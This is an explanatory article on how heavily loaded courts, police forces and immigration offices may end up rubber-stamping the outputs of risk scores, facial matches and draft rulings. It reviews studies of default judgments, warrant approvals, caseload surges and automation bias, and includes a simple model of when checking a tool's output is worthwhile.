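# De facto automation of decisions in overloaded courts and police forces

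## What does it mean for a decision to be automated in practice?

Courts and police forces in many countries use software to help decide, for example, whether a suspect goes to trial, whom officers arrest, or how a judge rules on a claim. Most of this software is decision support. It gives a score, match, recommendation or draft to a person, usually a police officer or judge, who has the formal power to decide and answers for the result. It is harder to establish whether that person actually makes the decision, because a judge with several hundred files waiting can approve whatever the software proposes, and the signed order will look the same as one the judge considered for an hour.

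Justice software is spreading. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, keeps a public register of it. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counted 176 tools, most of them European. Of the 51 added to the register in 2025, 33 were classed as decision support, a broad category that includes programs for summarising texts and for calculating sentences or compensation. CEPEJ had received no reports of a fully automated decision process without any human supervision, so a human is nearly always involved, at least formally.

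### Scores, matches and drafts

A risk score is a number or category estimating how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or be harmed. Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north-east of England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with researchers from Cambridge University. *Justice by algorithm* (Cilevičs, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, described how it worked. The developers trained HART on the records of 104,000 people whom the police had arrested over five years. It used a suspect's offending history, age, gender and home area to classify their risk of committing a serious new offence within two years as low, medium or high. People in the medium band could enter a four-month programme instead of being prosecuted, but people in the high band could not. Durham Police stressed that the score was advice and that a trained officer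 was responsible for each decision.

A detective submits a still from a shop's security camera, and facial recognition software returns photographs of people who resemble the face in it as possible matches. The detective then chooses whether to question or arrest one of them, and signs for that choice. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), written by the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, points out that police may find a suspect by facial recognition and then obtain an ordinary identification from a set of photographs. The prosecution can rely on that second identification at trial, so the software's part in the case can go unnoticed.

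Drafts are the newest of these outputs. The German project StruKI, one of the tools on CEPEJ's register, is meant to help courts process applications for legal aid and prepare costs orders (rulings on who pays the legal costs) in mass proceedings. The software prepares the text and a judge or court official signs it. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) place full responsibility for a ruling on the judge, who should review every output thoroughly before using it. Spain has a similar rule for what its law calls "assisted" acts. According to the official gazette, BOE (2026), a system-generated draft is not a ruling and has no effect until the competent authority validates it. This rule establishes who must validate a draft, but not how much of it they read in practice.

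Courts so far seem to use text-generating software mostly for modest tasks. When CEPEJ surveyed its national correspondents in October 2025, 46% of the 33 who answered confirmed that their courts used it. They mentioned summaries and editorial help most often, and none mentioned numerical estimates of how a case would end.

### Three ways to share a decision with software

In one arrangement, an officer who sees a HART score of "high" weighs it alongside other information. HART drew only on Durham's own data, so the officer may know things from social services or another force that the tool lacked. The officer may still agree with the score, but could have decided differently. The override rate is the share of cases in which the human decides differently from the tool's output, and the agreement rate is the remainder.

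In another arrangement, the officer glances at the word "high", ticks the box and moves on. This is de facto automation, in which a person formally decides but the software's output determines the outcome because the person does not examine it in practice. An older name for the officer's behaviour is rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal from a person or a machine without examining its merits. Even without a computer, a court can rubber-stamp a default judgment (a ruling for the claimant because the defendant did not respond) when the file contains only the claimant's papers.

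Open automation differs from both because a rule or law lets the software's output take effect without a human decision in each case. CEPEJ's finding that nobody had reported such a process is slightly at odds with the United Kingdom's *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*, which created an "automatic online conviction option". People accused of certain minor offences receive an electronic notice and, if they intend to plead guilty, may agree to a conviction online. The campaign group Fair Trials (2022) explained in its briefing on the bill that the procedure covers only offences that cannot lead to prison, and that a case can run from start to finish without court involvement. In a response quoted in Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*, the Ministry of Justice rejected the idea that anyone would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", reasoning that legislation would fix the standard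 penalty for each offence in advance and leave the software nothing to judge.

The ministry had a point, and it helps show what is distinctive about de facto automation. Legislators chose to automate online convictions, debated the choice in public and required a guilty plea, consent and a fixed penalty. Migration law has comparable limits. Under the rules for ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation system, software issues a permit by itself when its checks find nothing, but a human must handle every application that produces a hit. De facto automation has no such conditions because the decisions are not officially automated.

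### Why the line between assisting and replacing is hard to draw

*When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) shows that asking who takes the final decision does little to settle whether that decision is automated. Palmiotto, a legal scholar at the Hertie School in Berlin, used a survey of European migration authorities' systems and sorted them by the role their output plays in the procedure.

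Her taxonomy has four categories. A solely automated decision, which European data protection law singles out, is one without meaningful human involvement. Automated triage sorts cases so that they can be handled differently. After Brexit, the British government received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay, and software assigned the more complex ones to more senior caseworkers. Automated suspicion flags a person for further inquiry. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has used a tool that gives couples who register to marry a red or green grade, and a high-risk grade could lead to interviews, a home visit and a delay of up to seventy days. Automated evidence helps to prove a fact. In Canada, two sisters who had refugee status as Somalis lost it after a tribunal concluded, mainly from a photo comparison by facial recognition software, that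 they were Kenyan.

Outside the first category, a person makes the final decision, but the software's output can strongly influence it. Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. When two campaigning organisations challenged it in court, officials answered that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Officers did make the final decision and were free to decide either way, but the risk level determined how closely they examined the file, and applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were refused more often. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before the case was heard, so no judge ruled on its defence.

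Palmiotto warned that the categories overlap. The risk grade from the marriage tool stays available to the caseworker who later considers an application for permanent residence, so what first raised suspicion can end up being used as evidence. The same can happen with a facial match in a police investigation. She therefore proposed asking, for each system in its actual setting, whether the outcome is a decision at all, what the human's role is in relation to that outcome, what the human does with the software's output, and which fundamental rights are at stake. The answers depend on how staff work, which cannot be learned from the user manual, so the same program can be decision support in one police station and de facto automation in another.

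Palmiotto's account is based on migration cases and applies only partly to courts and police. It fits scores and matches well enough, but not draft rulings, which do more than route a case, raise a suspicion or prove a fact. A draft ruling already contains the decision and needs only a signature. Simpler writing tools can also affect decisions. Satterthwaite considered it extremely difficult in practice to separate tools that only assist judges from tools that can interfere with their decisions. A summary that plays down a piece of evidence may lead the judge to disregard it, and a program that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning. She concluded that in many circumstances, keeping a human in the loop will not ensure that the judge has decided independently.

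### The official warning

In *Justice by algorithm* (Resolution 2342, 2020), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe warned that police officers and judges may become over-reliant on artificial intelligence systems, "in effect abdicating their professional responsibilities". Paragraph 7.3 lists four pressures that may lead to this: scarce resources, lack of time, poor understanding of the system, and deference to its recommendations or reluctance to depart from them.

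The Assembly's "may" describes a risk, and neither the resolution nor the report behind it measured how often that risk comes true. Cilevičs cited a review of HART that had not excluded the possibility that some officers would prefer to leave risky decisions to the algorithm. He also quoted Andrew Wooff, an Edinburgh academic, who could "imagine a situation" in which an officer short of time relied more on the system than on personal judgement. The campaign group Big Brother Watch argued that because HART was supposed to catch dangerous people whom officers would miss, an officer who disagreed with it could never be sure that this was not one of those cases. This is a good argument, and it would hold even in a station with no backlog, but it is still about what officers would probably do.

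The reassurances in the same report are no better supported. Senior officers of West Midlands Police told Cilevičs that a human would always take the final decision and that the software would only inform it. This was a statement of policy, and neither side produced a count of how often officers departed from a score or a record of how long they looked at one. In 2026, CEPEJ found that countries still had no systematic way to collect and analyse data on what these applications do. Most of the useful evidence comes from researchers and auditors who studied particular tools.

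### Four claims in one

The Assembly's sentence, together with the worry about legal protection that usually goes with it, contains four claims. Each needs its own evidence.

1. People accept the tool's output.
2. They accept it because of their workload.
3. Their acceptance makes decisions worse.
4. Legal safeguards fail as a result.

Acceptance of a system's output is the easiest to observe, since many systems log both the output and the final decision. Spanish police, for example, reportedly keep the automatic score about 95% of the time when they use VioGén, a system that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence. Such logs don't show whether anyone thought about the case before agreeing with the system.

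The Assembly's list includes causes other than workload. Scarce resources and lack of time are matters of workload, but even a rested judge with few cases could understand a tool poorly or defer to it. This deference is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately seeking or weighing other evidence. If automation bias explains most of the acceptance, hiring more judges will not solve the problem. To show that workload is responsible, a researcher would want to compare similar cases, with the same tool, under heavy and light caseloads. Workload is at least a plausible cause, because courts buy these tools to save time, and Satterthwaite observed that the saving disappears if judges must repeat the tool's work by hand to verify it.

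Whether accepting a tool's output does harm depends on how good the tool is and how well the person would have judged without it. Over-reliance here means accepting a wrong output in a case the person would have judged correctly alone. This is narrower than the Assembly's "overly reliant", which covers any official who has stopped exercising judgement, whatever the result. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to disregard a tool's output, especially after seeing it err, even when the tool is the better guide. Where this is common, a high override rate is a bad sign. Durham deliberately chose a version of HART that wrongly rated more people high-risk so that it would miss fewer dangerous people. An officer who never overrode it would have passed on all of those wrong ratings, but would also have caught some dangerous people whom a colleague relying on instinct would have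 let go.

European data protection law's specific protections against automated decisions cover only those that are solely automated. As Palmiotto explained, they do not apply when a competent human with authority to disagree has also considered other factors. A police force or court can therefore cite the officer or judge at the end of the process as evidence that a human decided. If that officer or judge only signs, no human has really made the decision, and the suspect or litigant may have to prove this to receive the protections.

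## How carefully did overloaded courts and police decide before they had these tools?

If a court granted nearly every request both before and after it bought a tool, the tool may have changed very little. Evaluating a tool fairly therefore requires a measure of how carefully judges, court staff and police officers decided from the papers alone. Few courts can provide one, because they rarely record how long anyone looked at a file.

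### Debt judgments in Los Angeles

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, handles as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. Defendants respond in only about 6% of the debt cases filed there, so in most of them the court has to find any mistakes in the claim without the defendant's help. When the plaintiff is a debt buyer (a company that buys unpaid accounts from lenders and sues the borrowers), California law sets out what to look for. The debt buyer must, for example, state when the borrower last paid, sue within four years of that date, prove how much was outstanding when the original lender wrote the debt off, and trace every later owner of the debt.

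Staff lawyers known as research attorneys check the files for the judges. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues estimated in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) that these lawyers spend about four minutes on a case. In that time they have to verify more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages, which leaves less than twenty seconds for each requirement. The estimate comes from the number of requests and attorney-hours in a week. Nobody timed individual reviews, and some files surely get more time than others.

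The team, mostly computer scientists and legal academics at Stanford, worked with the court's own judges and attorneys to write guidelines for a proper check. They then audited 188 debt-buyer cases, filed in 2023 and 2024, in which the court had granted default judgment. Three law students checked each file separately, and the team used the majority view. The students needed an average of 14.1 minutes per case, more than three times as long as the court's lawyers had.

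In 4% of the cases, there was a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over or no proof that the plaintiff owned it. In 10%, the amounts in the request did not match the original complaint, and the court should have reduced the award. In 32%, the papers had lesser errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first, such as an address for the debtor that no evidence supported.

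Four per cent of 188 is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The law students also sometimes disagreed with one another, most often about the date of the last payment, where their agreement was 88%. But the team never counted an unclear finding as an error, so the percentages are lower bounds. If 4% held for all 30,000 requests, the court would be issuing more than a thousand judgments a year that it should have refused. This projection is rough because the audit covered only debt buyers, and other creditors' files may be better or worse.

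For about half of the sample, the team picked cases in which someone had requested a default judgment, regardless of what the court did with the request. There were 92 of these cases (the paper gives the number as 96 in one place). The court rejected none of them on the audited requirements, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. The outcomes alone don't show whether the reviewer overlooked the defect, noticed it and let it pass, or never reached the page.

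Lack of time is the obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. When Worledge and colleagues tested an AI assistant built for this court, the law students in the comparison group worked without it but had a checklist and up to ten minutes per file. They rejected 73% of the files with barring defects, but also 18% of the files without them, so they may simply have been stricter. The checklist could have helped as much as the extra time.

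### Search warrants in Utah

American police who want to search a home or a phone usually need a warrant. The officer swears a written statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, which roughly means good enough reason to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The person whose home or phone it is almost never knows about the application, and nobody argues the other side, as in the Los Angeles debt cases.

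Utah's "e-Warrants" system sends the affidavit to a judge without recommending a decision, and records to the second when the judge opens it and when the judge decides. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these records to analyse 33,465 applications that police officers submitted between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved over 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review lasted 3 minutes 3 seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. Approvals took a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds and denials 6 minutes 54 seconds, which suggests that judges expected to approve and slowed down only when something looked wrong.

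The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take an adult reading non-fiction at the average speed of 238 words a minute about four minutes to read, a minute longer than the typical review. De Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. But judges probably read legal papers faster than most people, and they can skip standard passages such as the officer's qualifications. The facts of the case had a median length of only 465 words, which an average reader could finish in two minutes. A typical three-minute review therefore left time to read the facts but little time to think about them.

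The fastest reviews are harder to defend. The researchers looked separately at warrants that judges approved within a minute, leaving out resubmissions and drunk-driving cases, which tend to be simple and urgent. In this group, the median review took 43 seconds and the median affidavit had 438 words of facts. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search, although the affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed justification.

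Utah's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that there were some inaccuracies. Court officials had earlier given The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) two innocent explanations for very short reviews. A judge who has already read and refused an application only needs to check the corrections, and an officer on a large investigation may submit several applications with the same facts. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither explains much of the overall pattern. When de Figueiredo and colleagues excluded resubmissions, the median approval time rose by three seconds. The median fell slightly when they excluded affidavits that closely resembled others, and rose by 21 seconds when they excluded drunk-driving cases.

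A larger gap in the study is that nobody knows how many of the applications deserved approval. Probable cause is a low standard, and officers who know what judges want have little reason to submit hopeless requests, so an approval rate of 98% could be right. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with weak or missing grounds, but they did not work out an error rate, and the state does not keep the text of refused applications for long. Decisions could be checked against known answers in Los Angeles and were timed in Utah, but neither place had both kinds of evidence.

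Differences between judges suggest that some did little checking. Within the same district, some approved nearly every application while colleagues approved fewer than 80%. Some also took nine or ten times as long as the fastest judge in their district. Judges did not receive applications at random, so a few may have had easier ones, but that is unlikely to explain such wide gaps over hundreds of applications. The researchers pointed out that these differences are also evidence that not every Utah judge approved applications without scrutiny.

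It is also unclear how much workload contributed to the short reviews. Each judge reviewed an average of 281 applications in almost three years, which at three minutes each is about fourteen hours of work, so warrants alone could hardly have overwhelmed them. The pressure may have come from the rest of their cases, or from the expectation that a judge will answer an electronic request at any hour. Habit may also explain the short reviews. For each additional year on the bench, judges spent about thirteen seconds less on an approval, after the researchers allowed for other differences. The researchers could not tell from their data which of these was the cause.

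Quick approval of warrants is older than electronic warrants. Richard Van Duizend and others observed 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study, which de Figueiredo and colleagues cite. The median time was two minutes and twelve seconds.

### What the warrants show about police

The Utah files also give some indication of how carefully officers prepared their requests. After a traffic stop turned up a stolen gun under a car seat, one officer asked for DNA samples from two people without giving facts that connected DNA to the case. Another officer apparently made a mistake on the form and entered a phone as the place to search. The judge approved that request in 39 seconds and seems to have reused the officer's text, so the warrant authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without saying whose it was. The error was probably harmless, but it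 illustrates what can happen when one human signs what another has drafted.

Evidence from other cities is similar. A study of nearly 250 drug-related warrants issued in San Diego in 1998 found that officers tended to justify searches with stock phrases instead of specific facts. After police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in a raid on her home in 2020, the US Justice Department investigated the force and found systematic problems with search warrants that lacked probable cause. According to press reports, the judge who approved the warrant for Taylor's home signed five search warrants within twelve minutes.

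These cases show that careless requests got through, but not how often officers were careless or how much time they had. Several officers in Utah told the researchers that they sometimes held back an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. A lenient reviewer can therefore affect more cases than would arrive by chance, because people who prepare requests learn where to send them.

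### When the caseload suddenly rises

To find out whether workload itself changes decisions, a researcher needs caseloads to rise for reasons unrelated to the cases being decided. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found such a rise in the US federal appeals courts. It served as a natural experiment, a historical accident that resembles a controlled trial.

In February 2002 the Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that reviews deportation and asylum decisions. The board began to let single members decide most cases, often without giving reasons, and far more people took their cases to the federal appeals courts. Most of the increase was in the Second Circuit, which covers New York and two neighbouring states, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the west coast and several other states. Their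 caseloads rose by more than 40%, while those of the other appeals courts changed little.

Huang studied ordinary civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, injuries and copyright. The surge in immigration cases affected these appeals only by taking up the time of the same judges and staff. Huang measured the reversal rate, the share of appeals in which the court undid at least part of the trial judge's ruling. Before the surge, it was about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Three years into the surge, it had dropped by about four percentage points in each, a fall of roughly a third. The rate stayed flat in the other appeals courts.

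An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit allowed a second test. By 1998, five of the court's thirteen judgeships were vacant. Reversals fell as the vacancies built up, then rebounded after the Senate filled four of them. Politics is a poor explanation, because the departures and the new appointments both shifted the court towards judges chosen by Democratic presidents, while reversals first fell and then rose. The later fall in reversals also persisted when Huang excluded litigants without lawyers and cases involving the federal government.

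This is much better evidence about workload than a low rejection rate in a busy court. The cases also had two sides, many with lawyers on both, so the effect does not depend on one side being absent. The overloaded judges more often left an existing decision alone. People fear something similar will happen with software, but here the existing decision came from a trial judge who had heard the case.

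The overloaded courts were not necessarily making more mistakes. Huang took seriously the possibility that an appeals court with little time may do better to trust a trial judge than to reverse in haste. Huang could not tell whether the judges themselves had changed or whether, for example, they were relying more on staff lawyers. The study covered only civil cases in two overloaded courts, and Huang warned against assuming that a similar surge elsewhere would have an effect of the same size.

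Research on deadlines is less settled. US federal judges face a reporting deadline known as the six-month list. De Figueiredo and others found that judges decide faster as a deadline approaches and appear to make more mistakes. Jonathan Petkun later examined the same list and also found that judges sped up, but the evidence on mistakes was mixed. Time pressure reliably makes people quicker, but how much accuracy they lose probably depends on the task and on how much slack they had before.

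### The load is still changing

Average caseloads in US state courts have fallen over the past decade, most sharply during the pandemic. However, de Figueiredo and colleagues note that the courts are still recovering from severe budget cuts in 2010. A court that has lost staff can be overloaded even if it receives fewer cases.

Other queues are growing quickly. The Board of Immigration Appeals, whose last attempt to clear a backlog flooded the federal courts, had almost 250,000 appeals waiting at the start of 2026. According to SCOTUSblog, the number had grown by 58% in fifteen months, while the board had fewer members to decide them. Debt collection filings in Los Angeles have been rising since 2022. In Utah, warrant applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to about 42 in January 2020, and the researchers suspected that one reason was the electronic system, which made applying easier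 and quicker.

AI may now be doing the same to civil courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of US federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers had risen from about 11% to 16.8%, and that more of the complaints were AI-written. Some of these people probably have good claims that they could not have put into writing before. Companies can use the same software, and Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use it to file more cases. Writing a claim now takes much less work, but someone at the court still has to check it. Courts therefore have a reason to buy AI tools of their own, and their workload may keep rising after they do.

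### Separating the tool from the workload

Courts without AI tools have approved almost everything put before them, sometimes faster than anyone could have read it, and the appeals court evidence indicates that a heavier load by itself can make judges less likely to disturb a decision. So when a busy court accepts nearly all of a tool's outputs, the tool may not be the reason. Suppose Los Angeles adopted software, and an auditor then found the court granting every request, including 4% that it should have refused. On its own, this finding would look like a clear case of de facto automation, but after comparing it with the earlier audit, the auditor would conclude that the software had made no measurable difference to those errors.

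A simple before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because the workload can change along with the software. Courts tend to buy tools when they are under strain, and managers may cut staff or assign more files once the tool is running. A better test would introduce the tool in some courtrooms before others, keep the number of files per reviewer the same, and compare the decisions with an independent review of what they should have been. That review is needed because, as in Utah, an approval rate is hard to interpret when nobody knows how many requests deserved approval.

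How good a tool has to be depends partly on the process it would replace. The court in Los Angeles spent about four minutes on each file and missed all six barred claims. Software that missed two of the six would do better than that, though it would be a poor substitute for a careful lawyer with fifteen minutes per file.

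## Why would a heavy workload make people accept a tool's output?

The overloaded appeals judges in Huang's study let more decisions stand, even though no software was involved. A tool gives busy officials another ready-made answer, and they might accept it for several reasons. Checking it takes time, a number on a screen is hard to forget, and many forms make it easier to agree than to disagree. Managers may count finished cases, and officials who override a tool may worry about being blamed.

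### What a check is worth to the person doing it

Suppose a court official receives a tool's output and can either sign it or check it first. From the official's own point of view, checking is worthwhile when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would find the error, *L* is the harm to the official from missing the error, and *c* is the effort of checking. Both *L* and *c* can be measured in minutes of the official's time. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a check finds 60% of the errors, and a missed error later takes the official an hour of explaining and redoing, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes, so the official would do a check that takes a minute and a half but not one that takes two minutes.

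This model uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of a backlog. The check may take no longer than before, but it now uses time the official values more, because that time could go to a file that is already late or an evening at home. If the official counts every minute double, a check of a minute and a half counts as three minutes and is no longer worth doing. A better tool can have the same effect by lowering *e*. The table assumes that *d* and *L* stay the same and that the official signs whatever goes unchecked.

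| Situation | Error rate of the tool | Worth of a check (minutes) | Cost of a check (minutes) | Does the official check? | Errors that get through per 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 5% | 1.8 | 1.5 | Yes | 20 |
| Backlog | 5% | 1.8 | 3.0 | No | 50 |
| Better tool, ordinary week | 3% | 1.08 | 1.5 | No | 30 |
| Much better tool, ordinary week | 1% | 0.36 | 1.5 | No | 10 |

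The tool with a 3% error rate makes fewer mistakes than the one with 5%, but more of its mistakes reach the final decision because the official has stopped checking its output. The unchecked tool lets fewer mistakes through only if its error rate falls below 2%. However, not checking saves the official 25 hours per thousand files, which the court may be able to put to better use.

Rushing the check doesn't help much. If the official spends one minute on it and finds only 30% of the errors, the check is worth 0.9 minutes, less than the minute it takes. A sensible official would instead look for the files that seem odd. Suppose half of the 50 errors are in 100 odd-looking files. A check is worth nine minutes in each of those and one minute in each of the other 900. Skipping the 900 would then be reasonable, provided the official can tell which files are odd.

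The larger problem is that *L* includes only what the official loses. If the official also bore the loss of a person wrongly held for two working days (960 minutes), a check of almost half an hour would be worthwhile. The law students who audited debt judgments in Los Angeles needed about 14 minutes per file. With the same 5% and 60%, a check that long would be worthwhile for an official only if each missed error lost them nearly eight hours.

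Officials also rarely know *e*. They have to guess it from the mistakes they notice, and someone who has stopped checking notices very few. The tool then seems more reliable than it is, and checking seems even less worthwhile. Officials could come to rely on the software this way without anyone deciding to trust it.

### The pull of a number already seen

An official who does check the tool's answer has usually seen it before opening the file. This can lead to anchoring, in which people's judgements stay too close to the first information they receive, even if it is wrong or irrelevant. A judge could read every page and still reach an assessment too close to the risk score. Time pressure may make this worse, though more time would not necessarily prevent it.

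Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how much 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, relied on an AI's estimates with and without time pressure. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images they had a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), their average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise. A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would on average have moved to about 39% without the countdown and 42% with it.

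That scale counts movement away from the AI's number as well as towards it, so some of the apparent reliance may be ordinary inconsistency between two sessions. The researchers also ran an analysis that accounted for direction. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the participant's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that participants' confidence hardly changed, averaging 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

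The countdown did not make people abandon correct judgements more often. Both with and without it, in 19 of 280 AI-assisted answers (about 7%), someone who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for a type of DNA test. After switching, people were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, this difference could easily be chance.

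The AI also made the pathologists more accurate overall. Under the countdown, their average error was 15.3 percentage points without the AI and 12.2 with it. Some of the extra reliance may therefore have been a good idea. Rosbach and colleagues pointed out that pressure in a real clinic tends to come from the number of cases, and a countdown may not have the same effect.

### When disagreeing takes more work

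Even when an official checks the output and finds a mistake, the software may make it easier to accept the output than to correct it. If a form already contains an answer, agreeing may take one click, while disagreeing means replacing the text and perhaps explaining why. The difference is larger when the software produces a full draft, because an official who rejects it has to write a replacement.

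The British Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool uses fixed rules to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), officials must explain a decision to reject a recommendation but not a decision to accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

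In the checking model, the extra work of rejecting an output reduces the value of finding an error. If an official who finds one must spend 20 minutes writing reasons and correcting the record, finding it saves only 40 of the 60 minutes. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 = 1.2 minutes on average, so the official would skip a check that takes 1.5 minutes. The duty to explain a rejection can therefore discourage officials from checking, even if they would willingly write the explanation after finding an error.

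The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it encouraged staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and set no targets for how many they accepted or rejected (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation did not carry it out, because someone still had to enter the action in another system. The department also said that IPIC did not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The Commissioner accepted this account, but the dispute was about which documents the Home Office could withhold, and nobody had asked him to judge how carefully staff reviewed the recommendations.

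The extra step is a safeguard if the person who enters the action thinks about it again, but much less of one if they have already decided and are just copying the result across. Privacy International feared that officials facing targets and backlogs would rubber-stamp recommendations, but its evidence was about the tool's design, not how often officials did this. Representatives of people affected by IPIC, quoted in a later Privacy International press release, said that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons. The form doesn't require reasons, so officials may have had some that they didn't record.

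### Targets and blame

The Home Office said it had no targets for acceptances, but its statement did not cover targets for the number of cases closed. Such a target can by itself encourage staff to agree with a tool, even if managers don't care how cases are closed. For example, a caseworker who had to close 60 files in a seven-hour day would have seven minutes per file. If accepting a recommendation took five minutes and rejecting it took twelve, the caseworker would need two or three quick acceptances to make up for each rejection. The pressure would grow as the day went on, and it would remain even if the caseworker had no particular faith in the tool.

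The effect of blame is harder to predict. An official who follows a tool and turns out to be wrong can point to the tool, while one who overrides it has to defend a personal judgement. But the public mostly notices one kind of mistake, the release of a suspect who then commits a serious crime. Nobody can observe that a detained suspect would have committed no crime if released. An official who fears blame may therefore lean towards detention, which means following a high risk score but overriding a low one.

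Some evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a risk score in August 2016. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the screen showed a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether staff noticed these errors.

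Staff investigated only 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, even though refusing took an extra step. They investigated 57% of the cases that had this label only because of the fault. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. For displayed scores between 11 and 15 on the 20-point scale, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They were not as good at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. This fits the idea that officials fear missing a dangerous case more than investigating a harmless one, though staff may also have found missing risk factors easier to spot.

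The hotline is good evidence that a tool's recommendation does not inevitably become the decision when a person must approve it. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it helped that staff still had the original records, had time to inspect them, and had learned the job before the score existed. An overloaded office may lack that time, and new staff will lack experience of working without the score. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

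Fear of criticism can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. They also cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, the judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low than ones that were mistakenly high, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply feared blame.

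### What happened when researchers added time pressure

Experiments can separate time pressure from the other causes, because everyone uses the same tool and nobody's career is at stake. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2023) asked lay people recruited online to prescribe medicine to imaginary aliens by matching each alien's symptoms to a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best medicine 20% and a wrong one 20%.

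In the larger of their two experiments, 316 people worked for twenty minutes, either with no timer or with timers that suggested a minute per alien. Among those who saw the AI's advice from the start, people without a timer followed wrong or second-best advice 41% of the time, compared with 59% for people with a timer. This is a large increase, although each group had only about 46 people. These rates are also a broader measure than over-reliance, because they may include answers people would have given without the AI. Among people who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, the rate rose less, from 36% to 44%.

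The timers only slightly reduced the accuracy of people who saw the AI's advice first. Their score fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while their time on each alien fell from 76 seconds to 41. The score of people without any AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. With the advice, people under time pressure accepted more bad recommendations, but they also saved time and still got many answers right. Whether a court should accept that trade-off depends on how the errors affect people, which a score for treating aliens doesn't measure.

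In the other experiment, 159 people each worked both with and without timers. Those who saw the AI's advice first followed wrong or second-best advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was gone, which may be why the two results were so similar. If officials behave the same way, clearing a backlog may not immediately restore careful checking.

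Time pressure can make people worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 lay people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. By design, the AI was wrong about half of the reviews. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. In one condition, they earned a bonus only if they were correct within 30 seconds. When a chatbot-written explanation accompanied the AI's answer, this time limit made people significantly less likely to correct a mistake by adopting the AI's answer, and also less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Both declines were less clear when the explanation consisted of highlighted words.

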